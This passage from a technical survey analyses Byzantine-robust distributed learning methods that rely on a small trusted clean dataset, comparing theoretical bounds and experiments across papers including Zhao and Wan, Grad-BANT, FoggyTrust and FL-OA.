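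Much of the remaining gap comes from the proof, which uses a bound of 22.7 to cover heavy-tailed noise, where normal noise gives 1.6. Repeating the argument for normal noise, with the rising threshold described above and all 150 honest workers as the starting group, gives $p=14$, $\lambda_c=6.6$ and an error of at most about 9.1. This calculation is not in the paper and omits chance fluctuations in the removal step. Under additive contamination with normal noise, the approach can therefore guarantee an improvement over auxiliary-only training even with 500 workers, although the published theorem does not show this.

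The published threshold $\lambda_c$, which is 90.8 at $p=27$, allows a large error under the following attack, which is also not from the paper. Suppose all 350 attackers shift their vectors by 20 in the same direction, which moves the average by 14 and creates a variance of 84. In each of 27 other directions, they add values that average to zero but create a variance of about 90. The 27th eigenvalue is then just below the threshold, so the server removes nobody. It uses its clean samples in those 27 directions and the workers' average in the shifted direction, so its error is about 14. With the lower threshold of 6.6, a similar attack could move the average by less than 4.

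### What "minimax optimal" means here

Zhao and Wan describe their rates as minimax optimal, meaning that no estimator can improve on their worst-case error by more than a constant factor. To prove this, they construct a case in which the population gradient is nonzero in just one of $d$ coordinates. The attackers choose their vectors so that the workers' messages look the same whichever coordinate it is, so an estimator can identify the coordinate only from the clean samples.

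The 2023 version of the theorem applies only if

$$N_A\le\frac{\ln(d/4)}{2\alpha\,(\ln(2/\alpha)+1)},$$

which is 5.04 in the running example. If $N_A$ counted clean images, the theorem would cover at most 5 of them and say nothing about a server with 50. In that theorem, however, a clean sample is as precise as one worker's gradient, which averages 120 images.

Zhao and Wan's paper appeared in revised form at AAAI, a large artificial-intelligence conference, in March 2026, with Zhao and five new co-authors. That version corrects the units. In the AAAI version of Zhao and Wan's theorem the limit applies to $\lceil N_A/n\rceil$, so it allows up to 600 clean images and covers the running example. (Its formula contains an undefined $\beta$, which the 2023 proof sets to $\alpha/2$.) For additive contamination, the new lower bound is

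$$\frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt{2\alpha}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt n}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{N_A}}\right).$$

In the running example, the lower bound is 0.15 and the upper bound is 47.6, more than 300 times as large. Even with unlimited workers, the upper bound would be 19 times the lower bound. The lower bound also doesn't account for the limited number of workers. A server that knew exactly which 150 workers were honest would still have an error of about 1.2. The two bounds match only in how they depend on $\alpha$, $n$ and $N_A$, and only once the number of workers is at least of order $d/\alpha$.

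The lower bound is also stated for too wide a range of clean sample sizes when few workers are honest, because the 2023 proof underestimates how many wrong coordinates a clean sample rules out. In the hard case, each clean sample rules out all but a fraction $\alpha/2$ of the remaining wrong coordinates. With $d=25{,}450$ and $\alpha=0.3$, five samples leave about two wrong coordinates, so the limit of five samples is about right. With $\alpha=0.1$, the formula allows ten samples, but four leave only 0.16 wrong coordinates on average, so the server can usually find the right one.

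The optimality claim also depends on what the theorem assumes about the noise. It limits only the variance, and in the hard case most coordinates are usually zero and occasionally very large. An average over 120 images is unlikely to behave like that. For normal noise with the same known variance in every direction, Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, show that much smaller errors are possible. They measure the error $\varepsilon$ in units of one vector's noise in a single direction, and prove that a list of

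$$L=\exp\!\left(O\!\left(\frac{\log^2(1/\alpha)}{\varepsilon^2}\right)\right)$$

candidates is enough to include one within $\varepsilon$ of the truth. Nothing much shorter works, and the length does not depend on $d$. Earlier list-decodable methods could not reduce the error below about $\sqrt{\log(1/\alpha)}$. A number of trusted vectors proportional to $\log L/\varepsilon^2$ then picks a good candidate.

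This result is far from practical for distributed training because it requires at least $d^{O(\log L)}+e^L$ untrusted vectors. With the unspecified constants set to 1, $\alpha=0.3$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the list has $L\approx 330$ entries, and the server would need more than $e^{330}$ workers. The result does show that under normal noise the error can fall below $\sigma/\sqrt{\alpha n}$.

How best to combine clean and untrusted data remains unsettled. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (2025) studies samples with different chances of corruption and identifies combining them as the main difficulty. Semi-verified learning is a special case of this setting, and according to Chen, Compton and colleagues, the paper posed the optimal rates for it as an open question.

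### From gradient error to model error

For a strongly convex, smooth loss, Theorem 4 of Zhao and Wan converts the gradient error into an error in the model. With a step size of at most $1/M$,

$$\|\theta_T-\theta^*\|\le\left(1-\frac{\eta c}{2}\right)^T\|\theta_0-\theta^*\|+\frac{2\Delta}{c},\qquad\Delta^2=\frac{6p\,\sigma^2}{N_A}\ln\frac{pT}{\delta}+\frac{15\lambda_c}{2\alpha}.$$

With about $d/\alpha$ workers, the error floor therefore has the same rate as the gradient error, divided by $c$ and with extra logarithmic factors. The theorem also requires $N_A\ge2\ln(mT/\delta)$ clean samples. For 200 rounds and $\delta=0.05$, the minimum is 29, so 50 are enough.

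The theorem's bound on the probability of failure includes a term $e^{-\alpha m/64}$ for each round. With 150 honest workers this term is 9.6%, so after 11 rounds the total exceeds 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing. The term is negligible with 84,800 workers.

A harder problem is that the proof applies a bound for a fixed $\theta$, but the server reuses its clean samples, so the model depends on them. Fresh clean samples in each round would solve this. A bound that holds at every $\theta$ and for every choice of $p$ directions would also solve it, but would bring back the factor $\sqrt d$, because one of those choices always contains the baseline's whole error. The final model's error is therefore proved to be free of $\sqrt d$ only when the clean samples are fresh in each round.

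### Regression tests with up to 200 parameters

Zhao and Wan first tested the method on simulated linear regression. They split 50,000 samples among 500 workers and gave the server 50 clean ones. The Byzantine workers sent vectors with each coordinate drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 0.2. Zhao and Wan compared the method with training on the clean samples alone and with the versions of the distance filter and Zeno described earlier.

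With 350 attackers, the new method matched the others at 25 parameters, clearly beat them at 50, and was the only one that still worked from 100 to 200. With 150 attackers, the distance filter and Zeno also worked at every size, though less well than the new method.

Auxiliary-only training was bound to struggle in the larger tests, since 50 samples cannot determine 100 parameters. The results do show that the new method got useful information from the workers. But the attack was so weak that plain averaging, which Zhao and Wan did not include in the comparison, would probably have worked too. Random vectors with mean zero mostly cancel, so the average of all 500 vectors is about 30% of the honest average plus a little noise. At 200 parameters, that noise has a length of about 0.24, while the population gradient typically starts with a length of about 20. An undefended server would therefore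 move in the right direction at about 30% of normal speed.

The tests in the AAAI version of Zhao and Wan's paper added a stronger attack. They used 400 or 100 attackers, models with 20, 50 or 100 parameters, and attacks that sent random vectors or flipped the signs of gradients. When 400 of 500 workers flip the signs of their gradients, the plain average points the wrong way, so this test does need a defence. With 400 attackers, the new method did about as well as the others at 20 parameters, and its advantage grew at 50 and 100. With 100 attackers, it was comparable or better.

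This method works particularly well against sign flipping. The honest vectors cluster around the population gradient and the flipped ones around its negative, so the workers disagree most along the population gradient. Their vectors determine this line very precisely, and the clean samples only have to supply the gradient's sign and length. The random attack has a similar effect, because honest workers differ from the attackers mainly along the same line.

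These tests used a smaller $p$ than the theorems require. The AAAI version set $p=5$ for 400 attackers and $p=2$ for 100, while the theorem requires $p>40$ and $p>10$ respectively. With 20 parameters and $p>40$, the server would take every direction from its clean samples, making the method identical to auxiliary-only training. The same is true of the 25-parameter test in the 2023 version, where the theorem requires $p\ge27$. A small $p$ worked because the attackers created only one main direction of disagreement. Attackers who spread out over several directions could defeat it, but neither version tested this.

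### MNIST tests

The MNIST tests, which use the 25,450-parameter network from the running example, are closer to the intended use. The new method did clearly better than Zeno, the stronger of the two earlier methods in this test, when there were 350 attackers, and its lead was smaller with 150. Zhao and Wan note that accuracy was lower overall than in earlier papers because the server had only 50 clean images.

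The AAAI version reports the same test with 400 and 100 attackers, using both attacks. The new method again did best, but its lead was clear only with 400 attackers. The size of the gain is hard to judge because the text gives no final accuracies and the plots label the vertical axis "Root Regression Loss" although the task is classification. The random attack was again weak because its noise had a standard deviation of only 0.01 in each coordinate, which gives a vector about 1.6 long. Averaging over all the workers reduces the attackers' noise to a length of 0.06.

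The published theorem does not cover these results, because it requires more workers than parameters and the network has about 50 parameters per worker. The results suggest that the method can help with far fewer workers than that, at least against attackers who do not adapt to it. A stricter test would use attackers who hide a shared shift behind decoy directions and include plain averaging in the comparison.

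## How the size, source and secrecy of the clean data matter

A bound of order $\sqrt{d/N_A}$ predicts that quadrupling the number of clean samples halves the worst-case error. Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov (2026), in *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization*, found that varying the number of clean images barely changed the best accuracy their method reached, and that the choice of images mattered far more.

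### A filter that works on compressed gradients

Their method, Grad-BANT, combines BANT's weights with a score like that of Zeno++, and it also shortens the workers' messages. Each round goes as follows:

1. The server draws a random matrix $S$ with $k$ rows and $d$ columns, where $k<d$. It sends the workers the current parameters and a seed from which they can rebuild $S$.
2. Each honest worker sends $y_j=Sg_j$, which has $k$ entries instead of $d$.
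3. The server expands each message to $u_j=S^Ty_j$ and gives it the score
$$s_j=\langle\bar g_0,u_j\rangle-\frac{M\eta}{2}\|u_j\|^2 .$$
4. It updates the workers' weights as BANT does, with the positive part of $s_j$ in place of the fall in trial loss.
5. It takes a step along the weighted sum of the vectors with positive scores.

If $M$ bounds the curvature of the clean loss, a step along $u_j$ lowers that loss by at least $\eta s_j$. One gradient on the clean data is therefore enough to score all the workers, as in Zeno++.

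Multiplying by $S$ is a Johnson-Lindenstrauss transform, which roughly preserves the lengths of vectors and the inner products between them. The $k$ needed depends on the desired precision but not on $d$. When six of ten workers flipped labels and messages were a tenth of full length, Grad-BANT reached 83.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10. It reached only 54.6% when the workers instead sent a random tenth of their coordinates, which distorts inner products much more.

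### From 100 to 2,000 clean images

For the size test, Shestakov and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 rounds, with messages at half their full length. All ten workers had the same mix of classes, and six flipped labels. The last column shows the best accuracy from training on the clean images alone. All figures are percentages.

| Clean images | Grad-BANT, best round | Grad-BANT, last round | Clean images alone |
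|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84.4 | 68.3 | 28.7 |
| 500 | 84.1 | 67.4 | 43.9 |
| 1,000 | 83.9 | 62.2 | 54.2 |
| 1,500 | 84.0 | 83.5 | 60.9 |
| 2,000 | 83.8 | 83.8 | 65.3 |

The paper also reports higher accuracies for Grad-BANT in this same setting, 89.4% with 100 clean images and 91.3% with 1,500, but the results it cites for them are the 84.4% and 84.0% above. The higher figures are also implausible, since Grad-BANT reached only 91.0% in 200 rounds with no attackers.

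The best-round figures overstate the accuracy a server could expect, because they come from the round with the highest accuracy on the test images. With 1,000 clean images or fewer, accuracy was much lower by the last round. A server could stop at the best round only if it had additional clean images to test on.

Even so, the workers' data helped. The four honest workers held about 20,000 images. With 100 clean images, Grad-BANT's best accuracy was 56 points above auxiliary-only training. With 2,000, the lead was still more than 18 points.

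Increasing the clean dataset from 100 to 2,000 images divides $\sqrt{d/N_A}$ by about 4.5, but the best accuracy did not improve, so the baseline's total noise did not limit training under this attack. This is consistent with inner products having a small error, which lets a server recognise honest gradients even when its own gradient is very noisy.

The result is consistent with the worst-case rate, which has to cover every possible attack, including the worst one, which exploits the sampling error in the clean data. Label flippers ignore the clean data. The theorem for Grad-BANT still includes the baseline's full error. If compression causes negligible distortion, that part of the bound is the same as AutoBANT's, so in the running example the Grad-BANT bound also shows no advantage over training on the auxiliary data alone.

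Other attacks did more damage in practice too. When 60% of workers used "A Little Is Enough", Grad-BANT's best accuracy was 53.9%, about the same as training on 1,000 clean images without any workers. Shestakov and colleagues varied the number of clean images only under label flipping, so their test does not show whether more clean data would help against this attack.

### Missing classes and biased clean data

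Turning a clean set of 1,500 images grey lowered the best accuracy only from 84.0% to 83.1%, while strong random alterations lowered it to 76.1%. When the clean set contained images from only five of the ten classes, accuracy peaked at 82.8% but fell to 63.6% by the end of training. With two classes, it never exceeded 16%.

If the clean set contains images from only two of the ten classes, the model can lower its loss on that set by never predicting the other eight. A gradient that would help the model learn those eight classes may therefore raise the clean loss and get a score of zero.

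More images from the same biased source do not solve this. If the clean samples come from a different distribution, the baseline has a systematic error $b$ as well as noise, and its mean squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\bar g_0-\nabla F\|^2=\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}{N_A}+\|b\|^2 .$$

If $b$ has length 10 in the running example, the error is about 24.7 with 50 clean images and 10.3 with 5,000, and it can never fall below 10.

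An uneven mix of classes in the clean data seems to do less harm than a missing class, since AFLGuard still worked well on MNIST when its clean set was uneven.

### Local clean sets for different groups of workers

When workers hold different kinds of data, no single clean set can represent all of them. Shestakov and colleagues tested this by dividing the classes and the number of images unevenly among the workers. At the most uneven split, accuracy without an attack fell from 91.0% to 84.2%. The drop was larger when 60% of workers flipped labels, from 86.2% to 74.2%.

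*FoggyTrust* (Rassou and Gonzalez, 2026) uses a separate clean set for each group of similar workers. Each group has a local server, called a fog node, which runs FLTrust with 100 clean images that match the group's mix of classes. A central server then combines the groups' updates without further checks, using either plain averaging or SCAFFOLD, which corrects for groups drifting towards their own best models.

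The experiment used 100 workers, 20 of them malicious. Half of each worker's images came from one class, and workers with the same main class formed one of ten groups. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. The Krum attack targets Krum, and the scaling attack enlarges malicious updates.

| Attack | FLTrust | FoggyTrust, averaging | FoggyTrust, SCAFFOLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 54.0 | 55.0 |
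| Label flip | 52.8 | 50.0 | 51.4 |
| Krum attack | 32.1 | 48.4 | 49.2 |
| Trim attack | 32.6 | 51.7 | 52.3 |
| Scaling attack | 50.4 | 52.1 | 55.6 |

FoggyTrust's large gains are against the Krum and Trim attacks. Rassou and Gonzalez think it did worse under label flipping because each fog node compares only ten workers, so a wrong score matters more.

The comparison favours FoggyTrust, which had 1,000 clean images in total while FLTrust had 100. When Rassou and Gonzalez divided a single set of 100 images among the ten fog nodes on MNIST, FoggyTrust's accuracy without an attack fell from 96.3% to 78.8%. FLTrust reached 95.2% with all 100 images in one place. Rassou and Gonzalez did not test FLTrust with 1,000 images, so FoggyTrust's gains on CIFAR-10 may come partly from the extra clean data.

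FLTrust was also unusually weak in these tests, with 33% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the Trim attack, compared with the 80% Cao and colleagues had reported. Rassou and Gonzalez acknowledge that they could not reproduce the original accuracies, and suggest that the model's starting point or the data preparation may have differed.

FLTrust and FoggyTrust were also tested on photographs from wildlife cameras in three African reserves, with one group per reserve. Under the Trim attack, FLTrust's accuracy fell from 63.8% to 43.0%, while FoggyTrust's fell only from 64.6% to 60.3%. But undefended averaging did best both with and without attacks, so neither defence was worth using there. One reason may be that 100 clean images per group cannot cover the 151 categories well.

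Local clean sets also require more trust, because the central server has to rely on every fog node and on the assignment of workers to groups. In the CIFAR-10 test, Rassou and Gonzalez knew each worker's main class, but a real attacker could lie about its group.

### Keeping data from an earlier training stage

A company that has already trained a model centrally can keep some of the training data as its clean set. Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) tested this in *Federated Art Chase*, first training a small image network on 40,000 sketches of ten kinds of object. Ten workers then trained only the network's last layer (12,810 parameters), while the server ran FLTrust with 1,000 of the original sketches as its clean set.

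In one attack, malicious workers labelled their circles as doughnuts. In the other, they planted a backdoor that made the model label any sketch containing a small white pattern as a doughnut. The table gives the percentage of targeted images that the final model misclassified as the attackers wanted.

| Attack | Malicious workers | Plain averaging | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 3 of 10 | 21.9 | 1.8 |
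| Backdoor | 5 of 10 | 31.3 | 4.0 |
| Backdoor | 10 of 10 | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| Circles as doughnuts | 3 of 10 | 12.6 | 0.8 |
| Circles as doughnuts | 10 of 10 | 97.8 | 97.8 |

The defence lengthened training by 6.4% and did not measurably reduce accuracy when no workers attacked. Training only the last layer makes a given amount of clean data more effective, because the server has about 13 parameters per clean image, compared with 509 in the running example.

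However, the workers' training added little. The model already classified 97.7% of the evaluation sketches correctly before they took part, and their training did not improve this. On the workers' own sketches, which Perifanis and Pavlidis had chosen to be difficult, accuracy rose only from 90.3% to 91.5%. When all ten workers mislabelled circles, FLTrust's overall accuracy ended at 88.0%, almost ten points below the starting model's.

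Perifanis and Pavlidis ran each test once, and their attackers did not adapt to FLTrust. The clean set also came from the same source as the evaluation sketches, which favours the defence. In practice, a company might build its clean set from old data that may no longer resemble what its users produce.

### Paying an outside auditor

Privacy rules may prevent the server from collecting clean data. In *FL-OA* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), an outside company holds the clean data and audits the workers. The server forwards each worker's update to the auditor, which computes its own update and compares their directions much as FLTrust does. To reduce noise, the auditor uses only the 30% of a worker's coordinates that are largest or most unlike those of other workers. It then returns the scores and the rescaled updates to the server.

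A round took 7.5 minutes, compared with 4.1 for FLTrust, mostly because of the extra traffic. Each update is 41.8 MB, so with 30 workers the auditor receives about 1.25 GB per round. It sends the same amount back, although it would only need to send two numbers per worker, the score and the factor for rescaling the update.

The server has to trust the auditor completely, because a dishonest one could give attackers high scores and honest workers low ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest averaging the scores of several auditors, which would further increase the traffic. The auditor also sees every worker's update, which can reveal private training data.

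Outsourcing the clean data does not improve the guarantee. The FL-OA theorem has the same form as FLTrust's, with an error of order $\sqrt{d/N_A}$ and the same term that leaves no valid step size. It also assumes that the auditor's and workers' data come from the same distribution.

The tests used less favourable data. In the most uneven standard setting on CIFAR-10, the auditor had 382 images, 79% of them from one class. When half of the workers sent random updates, FL-OA's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 63.0%, and FLTrust's fell from 74.0% to 34.4%. Zhang and colleagues caution against comparing the accuracies directly because FL-OA also changes how honest workers train.

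FLTrust's result is surprising even without that difference. In a network with more than ten million parameters, a random update typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.0003 or less with the baseline, so FLTrust should give it almost no weight. Yet Zhang and colleagues report a fall from 81.5% to 49.9% when all workers had the same mix of classes.

In a harder test, where each worker held images from only two classes, FL-OA's accuracy was below 60% without any attack, even when the auditor's images covered all ten classes. A representative clean set is not enough if honest workers' updates differ greatly.

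### Using each worker's own data

In the method of Jin and colleagues, each worker treats its own data as clean, so there is no shared clean set. In one version, for an unknown number of attackers, a worker accepts another worker's model if it seems likely to lower the loss on the receiving worker's samples.

Each worker needs to trust only itself, but it must fetch every other worker's model each time it updates its own. Its data may also be scarce or unrepresentative, so it can reject honest models trained on different data.

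The reference is not secret either, because attackers can request honest workers' models. In the version that accepts the closest models, an attacker can send a worker an exact copy of that worker's model, which always passes. If there are enough attackers to fill all the accepted places, each honest worker trains only on its own data, which is auxiliary-only training with $n$ samples instead of $N_A$.

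### Why attackers must not know the clean data

Zhao and Wan assume that attackers know nothing about the clean samples, whereas in the usual Byzantine model attackers know all the data on every machine. They consider this assumption realistic because a server can often get a few clean samples from a source that attackers cannot inspect. They also show that without this assumption, no method can reliably do better than using the clean samples alone when half of the workers are Byzantine.

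The attack reflects honest gradients through the baseline, replacing $g_j$ with $2\bar g_0-g_j$. With the earlier population gradient of (4, 3) and baseline of (3, 4), the honest workers' gradients cluster around (4, 3) and the attackers' around (2, 5). The baseline is halfway between the two centres, 1.41 from each, so it gives the server no reason to prefer either cluster.

If the noise is normal, nothing else in the data helps. The server would be just as likely to see the same clean samples and messages if the population gradient were (2, 5) and the attackers had produced the cluster around (4, 3). Any estimate is at least 1.41 from one of the two centres, so the server can't guarantee a smaller error than the 1.41 it gets by using the baseline.

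More workers only help the server locate the two centres more precisely. In the running example, 150 attackers could send reflected gradients and the other 200 could send the baseline, so that the full set of gradients stays symmetric about the baseline. The false centre would be about 45 from the population gradient, and the server could not guarantee an error below 22.6.

Attackers who don't know the baseline can still create a false cluster, but they cannot place it so that the baseline falls halfway between the false centre and the true one. The server can therefore use a few clean samples to pick the right centre, as it would from a short list of candidates.

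The secret may be hard to keep during training, even if the clean samples never leave the server. The server sends out new parameters after every step, which reveals the combined gradient it used. In Zhao and Wan's method, attackers who know all the workers' vectors could then work out the part that came from the clean samples. With $p=27$, each round would reveal the baseline in at most 27 directions. Learning all 25,450 directions would take more than 940 rounds even if the baseline stayed the same, but partial knowledge could help an attacker before then.

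### Which methods need secrecy or fresh samples

The error bounds for the distance filter, FLTrust, BANT and Grad-BANT hold even if attackers know the clean data and exploit the clean samples' error, so these bounds include the baseline's error in full. Zhao and Wan's bound avoids the factor $\sqrt d$ only because attackers cannot exploit that error.

Zeno needs secrecy only until the workers have sent their vectors, because it draws a new scoring batch afterwards. The theorems for ByGARS++ and BR-DRAG need fresh clean samples because they assume an unbiased server gradient in every round.

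Zhao and Wan's bound on the final model also requires fresh clean samples every round, which would prevent attackers from using what they learned in earlier rounds. But 50 new images in each of 200 rounds add up to 10,000 clean images. In the running example, a server that trained on those images alone would have a gradient error of only about 1.6, compared with 1.2 from pooling the data of all 150 honest workers.
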